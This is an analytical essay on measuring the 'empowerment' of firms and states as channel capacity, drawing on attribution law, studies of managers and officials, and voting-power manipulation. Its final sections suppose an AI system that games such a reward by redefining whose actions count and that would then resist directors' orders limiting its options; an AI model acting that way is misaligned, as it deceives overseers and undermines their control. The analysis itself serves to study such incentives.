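In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, Lord Hoffmann explained why the rules differ so much. Two investment managers had used money under the company's control to buy a large stake in a listed firm. New Zealand law required anyone holding such a stake to disclose it once they knew they held it, and the company argued that its board had known nothing. Lord Hoffmann held that a court must ask whose act or knowledge should count for the purpose of the particular law. This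 law was meant to reveal quickly who was buying shares, so the managers' knowledge counted as the company's, since otherwise a company could avoid its duty by having a board that paid no attention.

This reasoning makes it hard to borrow a ready-made action variable from the law. If the attribution rule depends on the law's purpose, an analyst who is not applying a law has to supply a purpose. The International Law Commission makes a similar point about its own rules, which it wrote for state responsibility and not for other purposes that require defining the state.

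### How senior is a senior manager?

Parliament has since added a broader test that prosecutors can use instead of finding a directing mind, though the older doctrine remains in force. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles. Section 196 of the Act makes an organisation guilty of a listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or "a substantial part" of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so.

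Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026, extends the senior-manager test from economic crime to all criminal offences (Hargreaves, 2026, *Section 250*). A company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

For the four-plant firm, it matters whether running one plant out of four counts as managing a substantial part of the business. The law firm Travers Smith calls this kind of question a fact-sensitive judgment. Suppose the input consists of the board's decision together with the output settings of any plant managers who count as senior. These people can coordinate with each other, and the remaining managers comply with the board nine times in ten, as before. The capacity then depends on how many plant managers count:

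| Plant managers who count as senior | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| One | 1.31 |
| Two | 1.56 |
| Three | 1.85 |
| All four | 2.32 |

The first row is the score for ratified decisions and the last is the score for members' behaviour. A legal rule that mixes the two gives a score in between. Moving a manager into the input removes a source of noise and adds a choice that the board does not have, so the score rises even though nobody at the firm has changed how they work. A court that found three of the four managers senior would be deciding who should be punished, and would have no reason to consider how well the firm could control its output.

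The main rules for states and companies translate as follows:

| Rule | What becomes the input | What stays in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| State organs and public authority (Articles 4 and 5) | Everything that officials and authorised bodies do in an official capacity | Private citizens, and officials' private lives |
| Acts beyond authority (Article 7) | Officials' disobedience and abuse of power as well | Acts with no link to the office |
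| Effective control (Article 8) | Operations that the state directs | Groups that the state only supports |
| Identification doctrine | Acts of people with full discretion in the matter | Shop managers and most other staff |
| Vicarious liability | Whatever employees do in the course of employment | Personal grudges and private errands |
| Senior-manager rule | Acts of senior managers within their apparent authority | Junior staff |

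### Answering for an act without controlling it

These rules determine who should answer for an act after it has happened, while a measure of capacity estimates beforehand what the group could bring about. Responsibility and capacity often coincide, as when a government orders a missile strike and both controls it and answers for it. They differ when people do what the group did not want.

An execution in Arizona shows how legal responsibility can differ from control. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, while a case about his treatment was pending. The decision lay with the governor of Arizona, who let the execution go ahead the same day, and the Court later held that the United States had breached its obligations. The International Law Commission treats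 it as irrelevant whether a federal parliament can compel one of its states to comply, but an analyst measuring the federal government's control has to know whether it can.

Under the new British rule, a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own senior manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Travers Smith regards the boundaries of the rule as untested. If Osborne Clarke is right, a finance director who defrauds the company may make it guilty of the fraud. Counting the fraud among the company's available actions would then credit the company with control over a crime committed against it.

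The reasons behind the broad rules explain why they are poorly suited to measuring empowerment. In 1898 the Spanish government defended state responsibility for unauthorised acts by arguing that there is usually no practical way to prove whether an official was following orders. This is a good reason for a rule about compensation, because a foreigner harmed by the police cannot inspect the ministry's files, but a poor one for a measure of control, which requires the analyst to find out what would happen if the orders changed. The Commission calls attribution a "normative operation" and bases it on legal criteria rather than a mere factual link of cause and effect, whereas the probabilities in a channel describe such causal links.

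Legal responsibility plausibly gives a group more control over the people who act for it, which could be a reason to favour the legal rules. A state that has to pay for police violence has a reason to train its police, and a company that answers for its managers will watch them more closely. This was probably part of what the legislators intended. But the compliance rate will already reflect any improvement. If compliance rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the board's decision carries more information about the plants, and the analyst can measure the gain without counting any disobedient act as the board's own.

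Some legal rules do follow control more closely. A state is not responsible for the acts of private people who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy. British companies can commit an offence by failing to prevent bribery by people who perform services for them. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a company can commit this offence without knowing about the bribe, but adequate procedures for preventing bribery are a defence. In channel terms, the person who pays the bribe remains part of the environment, and the company's choice of procedures is the input.

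That choice may still carry little information. If an agent pays a bribe in 20% of years when the company has no checks and in 2% when it does, the choice of whether to have checks carries at most 0.07 bits about whether a bribe occurs in a given year. This tenfold reduction matters a great deal to a prosecutor, but it conveys little information because in most years no bribe would have occurred anyway. Even where a legal rule identifies the right input, the size of a group's responsibility is a poor guide to its capacity.

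### Conduct that a state adopts later

Article 11 covers conduct that was not the state's when it happened but that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In the best-known example, militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found that the first attack was not an act of the Iranian state, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided it should continue, the occupation became the state's act.

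Adoption can even apply retroactively. In 1956 an arbitral tribunal held Greece liable for a breach of contract that the authorities in Crete had begun before Greece acquired the island, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued the breach.

Adoption of this kind cannot define the input of a channel. In the formula, the action must come before the reading, but a government may already know an act's results when it adopts it. Suppose a militia attacks in half of all months for its own reasons, and a government with no influence over it adopts every attack as soon as it happens. If each adopted attack counts as the government's act, the government's acts match the attacks perfectly, and their mutual information is 1 bit. But the government has no control over the attacks, because ordering or forbidding one would change nothing.

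The analyst can still treat the adoption as a separate action with later effects of its own. Khomeini's decision could not affect whether the militants entered the embassy, but it could affect whether the hostages were still there a month later. If the sensor variable starts after the decision, the choice between endorsing and ending the occupation is an ordinary input. A promise made in advance can also be an input. If a government promises to adopt any attack and the militia attacks more often because of it, the change in the militia's behaviour is an effect of the promise.

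### Decisions left to AI systems

All these rules assume that a human being, or a body of human beings, is behind the act. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that this assumption is failing. Companies may deploy AI systems on a large scale, but corporate law has no clear account of who is responsible when such a system in practice makes the decision. Government agencies also use AI to interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still assume human officials.

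The senior-manager rule in section 196 defines a senior manager as an "individual", which in British statutes normally means a human being. If a firm replaced a divisional head with an AI system, the system could run a substantial part of the business without being a senior manager. An analyst who used this rule to define the action variable would have to move the division's decisions from the input to the environment, even if the system made the same decisions as its human predecessor and the staff carried them out just as reliably.

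Courts might not let companies benefit from this gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed, treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but other judges might also treat a firm's AI system as one of the ways the firm acts.

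Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose that policymakers treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, and do not claim that the systems are persons or conscious. Their proposal is about designing institutions, and they do not apply it to empowerment, but it would suggest a different answer from the Air Canada tribunal's about whose acts count as the firm's. For the four-plant firm with an unreliable AI chief executive, the tribunal's approach would credit the firm with all 2.32 bits of the system's outputs. If the system were instead a separate actor, the firm would have only the 0.53 bits that the board's instruction carries.

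## How the choice changes the measured control of firms and states

For one firm with an unreliable AI chief executive, the two legal approaches gave 2.32 bits and 0.53 bits. The gaps are nearly as wide when everyone involved is human. For the original four-plant firm, the scores are:

| Action variable | Empowerment in bits | Equivalent number of reliable options |
|---|---|---|
| Board's two decisions | 0.92 | 1.9 |
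| Chief executive's three orders | 1.09 | 2.1 |
| Managers' behaviour, independent | 2.03 | 4.1 |
| Managers' behaviour, coordinated | 2.32 | 5 |

The last column gives the number of buttons on a perfectly reliable panel with the same capacity.

The chief executive scores higher than the board because of the extra order to run two plants. The independent managers score higher still because their disobedience no longer counts as noise, and because they can run one or three plants, which nobody orders. If the managers coordinate, they can make all five counts of running plants equally likely, which adds the last 0.29 bits.

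The 1.40-bit gap between the board and the coordinated managers comes from the managers' disobedience and the board's short menu, but there is no unique way to divide it between them. If the managers became perfectly obedient first, the board would gain 0.08 bits, and lengthening its menu to five targets would then add the other 1.32. If the menu were lengthened first, the board would gain only 0.19 bits, and perfect obedience would then add 1.21. The order matters because each change adds little without the other.

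Small differences between scores also mean little for a single decision. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a capacity describes what coding can achieve over repeated uses, as the number of uses grows without bound. A board with 0.92 bits could transmit close to 0.92 bits per quarter almost without error only by spreading each message over a great many quarters, which no board does.

### Changing one fact at a time

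The scores also respond differently when something about the firm changes. Each row of the next table alters one fact and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change | Board | Chief executive | Independent managers | Coordinated managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.09 | 2.03 | 2.32 |
| Compliance rises to 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.03 | 2.32 |
| Compliance falls to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.03 | 2.32 |
| Sensor records each plant separately | 0.92 | 1.22 | 4 | 4 |

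The board's score falls steeply well before compliance reaches 0.5. It is 0.69 bits at a compliance of 0.8, 0.38 at 0.7 and 0.11 at 0.6. The score is also zero if all four managers agree to hold their plants at low output whatever the board decides, because both of the board's decisions then lead to the same result. The managers still score 2.32 bits, because they could have set the plants differently.

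A mutiny therefore reduces the firm's empowerment to zero under one definition and leaves it unchanged under another. Both results are valid, for different purposes. A competitor wondering whether the board can carry out a threat to flood the market needs the board's figure, which is zero. A government worried about what the people in the plants could do to the town's supply needs the managers' figure.

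The last row differs only in using a finer sensor. The board's score doesn't rise, because knowing which plants disobeyed does not help an onlooker infer which of two decisions the board took. The chief executive's score rises a little, because the order to run two plants specifies which two. The managers' score rises to 4 bits, so the gap between the definitions widens from a factor of 2.5 to more than 4.

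### Two firms that trade places

The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of firms, so it matters even to an analyst who only wants to compare them. Suppose a smaller firm has three plants, its board also chooses between "expand" and "contract", and its managers always do what the board decides.

| Action variable | Four plants, compliance 0.9 | Three plants, compliance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Board's decision | 0.92 | 1.00 |
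| Managers' behaviour, independent | 2.03 | 1.81 |
| Managers' behaviour, coordinated | 2.32 | 2.00 |

The smaller firm has more control than the larger one if the board's decision counts as the action, and less if the managers' behaviour does. The first result holds as long as the smaller firm's managers comply with the board at least 93% of the time.

A group's score depends on different things under each definition. The managers' coordinated score is log₂(n + 1) for a firm with n plants, so it depends only on size. A firm with 100 plants scores 6.66 bits even if no manager has ever followed an instruction. Coordination also makes more difference to the score in a large firm. If the 100 managers choose independently, they score only 4.37 bits.

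The board's score depends on how often managers comply, but less than one might expect. If each manager in the 100-plant firm complies only 60% of the time, independently of the others, about 60 plants run at high output after "expand" and about 40 after "contract", so an onlooker can usually tell the two decisions apart. The board scores 0.92 bits, the same as the board of the four-plant firm with 90% compliance, although around 40 managers defy it every quarter. A high score for a large organisation therefore shows that its decisions have a recognisable effect on the total, but not that most of the organisation carries them out.

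### Laws that officials ignore, and acts without a law

A state resembles the firm with 100 plants, since many agencies carry out each law, some more diligently than others. Suppose a legislature either requires or forbids an inspection, and four regional agencies decide whether to carry it out. Two always follow the law. The other two ignore it and inspect in half of all years. Average compliance is 0.75, because the two agencies that ignore the law still comply half the time by coincidence.

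If the sensor records the number of regions with inspections, the legislature has 0.75 bits of control. It would have only 0.54 bits if each of the four agencies complied three times in four. Uneven implementation therefore gives the legislature more measured control than even implementation with the same average compliance. If the sensor records each region separately, the legislature scores a full bit, because an observer can tell what the law is from the two diligent regions alone. This national score does not show that the legislature has no control over inspections in the other regions.

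Officials can also make only one kind of error. Suppose they never act without a statute but ignore half the statutes that tell them to act. The legislature's decision then carries log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits about whether they act. Now suppose they always act when a statute tells them to, but the executive orders the same action half the time when there is no statute. The score is again 0.32 bits, because ignoring a statute and acting without one lower it equally. If both happen half the time, passing a statute doesn't change how likely officials are to act, and the score is zero.

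Whether the state has lost control depends on whose acts count as the state's. If its action is whatever its officials do, it has 1 bit in all of these cases, even when the whole civil service ignores a statute. International law supports this definition for assigning responsibility, because it treats both parliament and the police as organs of the state. If the state's action is what the executive orders, and officials obey the executive, the state again has 1 bit. An executive that governs without the legislature then doesn't reduce the state's measured control, although the constitution may have stopped working.

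One compromise is to count only the executive's lawful orders. Tsiokos computes feasible empowerment from a fixed starting state, which for a government would include the laws in force. If an executive needs a statute to send troops abroad, it has two lawful options once the legislature has passed one, and scores 1 bit. Without the statute, it has one lawful option and scores zero, even if the army would immediately obey an unlawful order. The score measures only what the executive may lawfully do, so it is a poor guide for a neighbouring country that fears an invasion.

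None of these figures includes the difficulty of passing a law at all, which Coleman's power to act measures.

### How much officials matter in practice

The invented examples use compliance rates chosen for easy arithmetic. The best evidence on the size of such gaps in a real state comes from government purchasing in Russia. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studies this case because the central government writes the rules while each school, hospital or ministry buys its own supplies. For standard goods, the officials in charge need only follow the rules and pay as little as possible.

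Best and colleagues collected the records of electronic auctions from 2011 to 2016. They used the wording of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories so that they could compare similar purchases. Their main analysis covers 11.3 million purchases by 37,722 officials and 44,560 organisations. Because many officials worked for several organisations and many organisations used several officials, they could separate the effect of the official from that of the organisation. When an organisation switched from an official in the worst quarter of officials to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average.

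In the headline result, officials and organisations account for 39% of the variation in prices, with roughly equal contributions from each. The 39% is the ratio of two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, 0.49 for the combined effect of official and organisation and 1.28 for the variation in prices that remains after allowing for the type of good and the month. As a share of variance, the more usual measure, the combined effect is about 15%, which is still a lot for people who all work under the same rules.

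The less effective officials tended to put obstacles in the way of bidders, but they were not necessarily disobedient. One official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a supplier for leaving out the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. Regional measures of corruption did little to predict which officials paid more. A single compliance rate would miss this variation, because two officials can both obey a rule and get very different results.

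Best and colleagues also studied a change in the central government's rules. A presidential order listed goods for which Russian manufacturers received a 15% advantage over foreign ones. The rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it and 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Prices rose for some officials, and the average price hardly changed. Best and colleagues argue that ineffective officials had previously attracted few bidders, so the advantage brought in new domestic ones.

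The order seems to have had almost no effect on the average price the state paid, but it had a clear effect on the prices that each group of officials paid. The state's measured control therefore depends heavily on which of these prices the sensor records.

These studies measure variation in outcomes, which a rough calculation shows is only loosely related to capacity. Suppose a ministry can choose between an official from the worst quarter and one from the best, and the prices of separate purchases vary independently around the average in a bell curve. Because the 18% difference is small beside the ordinary variation in prices, the ministry's choice provides only about 0.004 bits of information about the price of a single purchase. But it provides about 0.97 bits about the average price of 1,000 purchases, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two options. The same effect can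 therefore be measured as almost no control or almost complete control, depending on whether the sensor records one price or the average of many.

### How much managers matter in practice

For firms, the question is whether their policies depend on who manages them. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked about 500 senior executives across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each executive had spent at least three years at each of two or more of these companies. Bertrand and Schoar tested whether knowing who the executives were helped to explain what a company did, after allowing for lasting differences between companies, the year and changes in each company's situation.

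Accounting for individual managers increased the share of variation explained by a little over four percentage points on average, after an adjustment for the number of variables. The gain was about 11 points each for acquisitions and diversification, 10 for interest coverage (a company's earnings relative to its interest payments), 7 for dividends and only 2 for the level of debt. Managers in the top quarter for acquisitions added 0.44 purchases of other companies a year and those in the bottom quarter subtracted 0.49, compared with an average of 0.7.

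Division heads and chief operating officers accounted for much of the result on acquisitions. If that is right, an analyst who counted only the chief executive's orders as the firm's action would miss people who influence some of its largest decisions. *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019) studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and found that the other managers also had important effects on performance, though smaller ones than the chief executives.

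Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect, because companies don't choose executives at random. A board that wants to grow by buying other companies may hire someone known for doing so. The company's policy would then change when the manager arrived, just as it would if the manager had imposed the change, but the board would have been in control. The account of such a company depends on whether the board's decision or the chief executive's orders are treated as the action, and the correlation between managers and policies is consistent with both accounts.

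Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and mostly found weaker effects. They then created artificial data by randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked. These imaginary careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Much of the apparent influence of managers may therefore come from the statistical method, which gives each manager a separate term and so can easily fit chance variation. An estimate of mutual information from a few years of a company's records would have a similar problem, because a small sample tends to make unrelated variables look connected.

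Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that some earlier studies found a significant effect of chief executives on performance while others found none, and that nearly all the studies tested their models on the same data used to fit them.

*CEOs and firm performance* (Koren, Orbán and colleagues, 2025) uses records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. It assigns strategic decisions to the owners and operational decisions to the chief executive. To remove the part of the effect due to chance, it compares real changes of chief executive with invented ones at firms whose leadership had been stable. A better chief executive raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. These effects are modest, but they cover only the decisions assigned to the chief executive and do not include the owners' share of control.

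The effect of a chief executive may also depend on the firm. Dahlstrand, László and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries* that a poor match between the two can lower a firm's productivity by up to 20%. The same orders from the same person may have very different effects in two firms, so an analyst can't use one firm's channel probabilities for the other.

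### A capacity that nobody has measured

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the channel capacity of a real firm or state, however its actions are defined. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility of measuring the "control information" in an organisation but describes its contribution as preliminary steps.

The closest calculation for simulated agents comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020). It defines joint empowerment as the information that all the agents' actions together carry about the next state, and describes this as their collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism". This in effect treats the members' behaviour as the group's action. The paper uses the measure as a convenient substitute for calculating every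 agent's influence on every other, and does not argue that the agents form one organism.

*Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) repeats a textbook example by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby about a general with ten signallers. Each sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which makes 576,000 bits a day in total. Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a controller can only cancel as much variety in its surroundings as it can produce itself. The general's army faces about 17 times more variety than the signallers can handle, so the general cannot be in full control. The army is imaginary, and the calculation covers only the messages. The 576,000 figure would be the same if every signal arrived but the soldiers ignored them all, leaving the general with no control over the battle.

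A real measurement would need the probability of each outcome after each possible decision, with the decision set by intervention. The Russian preference rule comes close to providing this for one decision. From 2011 to 2014 it lapsed at the end of each year and returned in May or June with a revised list of goods, so Best and colleagues could compare prices with and without it. In principle, one could estimate a capacity for the choice of whether to have the rule. But that estimate would cover only two options, and a legislature can pass an enormous number of other laws whose effects nobody has observed.

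## How a score can be raised by redefining the channel

Nobody has measured the empowerment of a real firm or state, and whoever lists its actions has a lot of freedom. The facts about the four-plant firm support several scores between 0.92 and 2.32 bits. If money or legal protection depended on the score, people would have reasons to argue for one list over another.

To tell a real gain in control from one created by redefinition, the analyst can keep the action and sensor variables fixed and calculate the capacity before and after the change. If the managers start following every decision, the board's score rises from 0.92 bits to 1 under the same definition, so the gain is real. If the score rises to 2.32 bits because the analyst now counts the managers' behaviour as the action instead of the board's decisions, nobody can do anything new. Some real changes also raise the score without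 giving the group anything worth having, and others give control to one part of the group by taking it from another.

A group might want a high score if a fund supported organisations in proportion to their empowerment, or if a law gave stronger protection to groups with more control to lose. Other groups would want a low score. For example, a firm under investigation by a competition authority could argue that its only actions are two possible resolutions each quarter.

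An AI system could have the same incentive. Heitzig and Potham recount that researchers have explored giving AI agents the task of increasing a human user's channel capacity. If the user were a firm and the AI system could influence what counted as the firm's actions, changing that definition might be the easiest way to earn the reward.

### More options on the menu

Adding an option never lowers capacity, because capacity is calculated for the best way of using the options, which can leave the new one out. An analyst who lists too many options can therefore overstate the group's control but not understate it.

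Adding the middle order, which tells two named plants to run at high output, raises the four-plant firm's score from 0.92 to 1.09 bits. The gain is real if the board has begun to pass this third resolution and the managers follow it as they follow the others. If the analyst has only found in the statutes that the board could pass it, the gain depends on whether the directors would ever do so and whether the managers would know how to respond.

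Adding duplicate resolutions, such as "grow" or "increase output" alongside "expand", leaves the capacity at 0.92 bits. Adding a resolution to toss a coin between expanding and contracting doesn't raise it either, because the result is a mixture of effects the board could already produce.

This protection disappears if the sensor registers a difference that nobody cares about. Suppose the board can print each resolution on any of 16 colours of letterhead, and the sensor records the colour as well as the number of plants on high output. The board now has 2 × 16 = 32 distinct actions. The colour always comes out as ordered and has no effect on the plants, so the two capacities add up to 0.92 + 4 = 4.92 bits, and more than four fifths of the firm's measured control is over the colour of its letterhead. Even the coordinated managers have only 2.32 bits of control over output, and the firm would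 need 79 plants instead of four to raise that figure by 4 bits.

The calculation is correct, since the board does control the colour of the paper. Trivial options like this are also the most efficient way to raise the score. A manager may ignore an order to a plant, but the choice of paper needs almost nobody's cooperation and so loses almost no information. A group can therefore raise its score more effectively by varying its press releases than by improving its discipline.

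Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of an individual's power would not remove the padding by itself, because it treats all of a person's possible goals alike. If each of the 16 colours counts as a goal, someone who can reliably obtain any of them gains up to 4 bits on that measure too.

### Absorbing outsiders

If the group's action is its members' behaviour, adding members never lowers its coordinated capacity. To prove this, let A be what the present members do and B what some outsiders do. The chain rule for mutual information states that

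I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A).

The last term is the information about S that the outsiders' behaviour adds once the members' actions are known. It cannot be negative, so A and B together always carry at least as much information about S as A alone.

If the members choose their actions A in the way that gives the group its present capacity, and the outsiders' actions B follow their usual pattern, then by the chain rule A and B together carry at least that much information about the outcome. The coordinated capacity of the enlarged group is the maximum over all joint patterns of behaviour, including this one, so it cannot be lower than the original group's capacity.

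The proof requires only that the sensor stays the same, so the outsiders need not know they are being counted as members, and they may even be enemies of the group. A firm could count a competitor's staff as members, and its score would stay the same or rise. A state could do the same with its citizens abroad or with a neighbouring state's citizens.

Independent capacity can fall when the analyst adds a member. Suppose one of the two people hauling the cart always copies the other. The leader alone then has 1 bit of control over the cart's direction. If the analyst counts the follower as a member too and assumes that the two choose separately, the pair has at most half a bit.

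A firm can absorb someone on paper without gaining control. Suppose the town has five plants, the firm runs four, and the sensor counts how many of the five are on high output. The manager of the fifth plant starts as an outsider who sets its output by tossing a coin.

| Fifth plant's manager | Board's decision | Members' behaviour, coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, tosses a coin | 0.87 | 1.58 |
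| Member on paper, still tosses a coin | 0.87 | 2.58 |
| Employee, complies nine times in ten | 0.96 | 2.58 |

While the fifth manager is an outsider, the other four do best by aiming for zero, two or four plants, so that no two targets can produce the same count, whatever the random fifth plant does. This gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Listing the fifth manager as a member raises the score by one bit, to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, because the five managers together could produce any count from 0 to 5. Only the membership list has changed. If the fifth plant had always stayed on low output, the gain would have been 0.26 bits.

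The board's score doesn't change until the fifth manager begins to comply, when it shows a real gain of 0.09 bits. The members' score stays the same at that point, so it reflects only the change made on paper.

### Blocs, mergers and false names

The incentives to merge, split and invent members are better understood for voting than for empowerment. Voting researchers usually measure a voter's power with the absolute Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that the voter's vote decides the outcome when everyone else votes by tossing a coin.

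Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated this probability for nine voters under different arrangements. Members of a bloc first vote among themselves, then all vote for whatever the bloc's majority prefers.

| Arrangement | Member of a bloc | Voter outside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
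| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | | 0.250 |

Joining a bloc helps the members, but the outsiders lose so much that the average falls. If three of nine voters form a bloc, the other six have a reason to form blocs too, and then all nine have less power than they started with. Gelman describes this as an unusual prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating with a few people is the selfish choice. The best size for a single bloc among n otherwise separate voters is about 1.4√n. In an assembly of 100, a bloc of about 14 raises its members' power from about 0.08 to 0.18. If everyone joins a bloc, members' power falls to about 0.06. Gelman conjectures that no arrangement is stable, because some set of voters can always gain by changing it.

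Members of a voting bloc commit themselves to voting with its majority, so they gain real power and outsiders lose some. By contrast, when an analyst enlarges a group on paper by adding the fifth manager to a list, that manager loses no power.

*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) contains the closest parallel to the chain-rule result. It distinguishes a voluntary bloc from an annexation, in which one voter takes over the votes of others, as when a shareholder buys more shares. Annexation never lowers the annexer's absolute Banzhaf power, and when one voter annexes another, the combined voter's power equals the sum of their previous powers. This resembles the result for membership, except that the shareholder can use the acquired votes, while a firm that lists a competitor's staff as members cannot tell them what to do.

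Felsenthal and Machover ask what the interests of a voluntary bloc could be, using the example of a hypothetical alliance of Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal in the European Council of Ministers. These countries would still disagree on many questions, so they would need an internal rule for instructing their common delegate. The influence each country gained would depend on both that rule and the alliance's power.

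Gelman's bloc of five decides every vote, so its power is 1. Before the merger, the members' separate powers added up to 1.37, which makes the merger look like a loss, yet each member's influence on the outcome rose from 0.273 to 0.375. A group's total can thus move in the opposite direction from each member's control. Coordinated capacity has the same limitation, and it doesn't specify an internal rule from which to calculate the members' shares.

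A player can also gain by splitting into two. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, studied players who divide their votes between themselves and a fake participant, a manipulation that is hard to detect online. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Aziz and colleagues assume that the players share a payment in proportion to an index of power. Suppose three players have two votes each and the quota is six. All three must agree, so each receives a third. If one of them splits into two players with one vote each, all four must agree and each receives a quarter, so the player who split now receives half.

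Splitting can also lower a player's share. If the quota is five, it reduces the player's share from a third to a quarter under the Banzhaf index and to a sixth under the Shapley–Shubik index. Annexing another player can also lower the annexer's score when the index measures shares instead of absolute power. In one game with seven players and a quota of eleven, a player with six votes annexes a player with one. The annexer's absolute power rises from 0.516 to 0.531, but its share of the total falls from 0.478 to 0.472 because the other players gain proportionally more.

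Aziz and colleagues prove that a player can at most double its share by splitting in two, and that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) and *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) show that some related manipulations belong to a class of problems that researchers believe is even harder. These hardness results describe the worst case. Aziz and colleagues also tried every division of a player's votes into two whole numbers in randomly generated games with 5 to 24 players. They found at least one profitable split in more than 92.5% of games for the Banzhaf index and more than 95.5% for the Shapley–Shubik index, although most of the splits they tried were harmful.

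A group's coordinated capacity is easier to manipulate because adding a member never lowers the score, so no search is needed. False names are also more profitable. A player in a weighted voting game who uses them has to divide a fixed number of votes among them, but the managers' union scored the same 2.32 bits as the firm. The four managers could register ten such unions, and a fund that paid groups according to their scores would pay them ten times for the same four plants.

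The trick mostly fails when the action variable is a club's ratified decisions, because a club whose resolutions nobody follows scores zero. For the clubs to score above zero, the managers would have to let each club's resolutions influence the plants, and the clubs would then interfere with one another.

### Naming a more capable representative

A group can also raise its score by naming a representative with more control than its current one. Its score then becomes the new representative's capacity, even if no member can influence what that representative does.

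Suppose an AI system manages the town's traffic lights and can choose among 1,024 timing plans, each with a distinguishable effect on traffic. If the sensor variable includes traffic, naming this system as the firm's representative gives the firm log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment, even if nobody at the firm can give the system instructions. The traffic system would add nothing with the original sensor, which counts only plants, so raising the score this way often requires changing the sensor too.

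An AI system that the firm already uses could propose that its own outputs count as the firm's actions. The AI chief executive, for example, follows the board's instruction only nine times in ten. If its reward is the capacity of the channel from the board's instruction to the plants, that reward is 0.53 bits. If it persuades the analyst to treat its own outputs as the firm's actions, its reward can rise to 2.32 bits without any change in how the plants run.

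The new definition also changes the system's incentives, because any limit on its own options now lowers its reward. If the directors ordered it to carry out only their two decisions, its score would fall from 2.32 bits to 1. A system that sought the reward would therefore have a reason to resist an order from the firm it is supposed to empower.

When the input is the board's instruction, the system has an incentive to obey the board. Following every instruction raises the score from 0.53 bits to 1. The system can then reach the maximum of 2.32 bits by offering the directors five possible targets and carrying out whichever one they choose. The maximum is the same under the other definition, but there the system reaches it by keeping all the options for itself.

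Requiring the members to authorise their representative would make self-appointment harder, but not impossible. A capable system could recommend a broad mandate to a busy board, and the directors might approve it without considering what control they were giving up.

### Replacing the managers with machines

The firm could also replace its four managers with machines that always do what the board decides. The board's score then rises from 0.92 bits to 1.00, or to 2.32 if the board gives itself five targets to choose from. The managers' control over the plants, which was 2.32 bits if they coordinated, falls to zero.

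This change passes the test for a real gain because, under a fixed definition, the board can now do something it could not reliably do before. A competitor would be right to take the board's threats more seriously. An unreliable manager affects the board's score in the same way as a faulty valve, and few people would accuse a firm of gaming a measure by repairing a valve.

But the reorganisation raises the firm's score only if the board's decision counts as the firm's action. If the members' behaviour counts as the action instead, the only remaining members are the directors, whose votes choose between two outcomes. The firm's score then falls from 2.32 bits to 1, and returns to 2.32 only if the board adopts the five targets.

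When the board uses its two decisions equally often and the managers comply nine times in ten, the count carries 2.08 bits, of which 0.92 come from the board's decision and 1.16 from whether the managers complied. If machines replace the managers and the board's two decisions stay the same, the count carries 1 bit, all of it from the board, so the board gains 0.08 bits while the managers lose 1.16.

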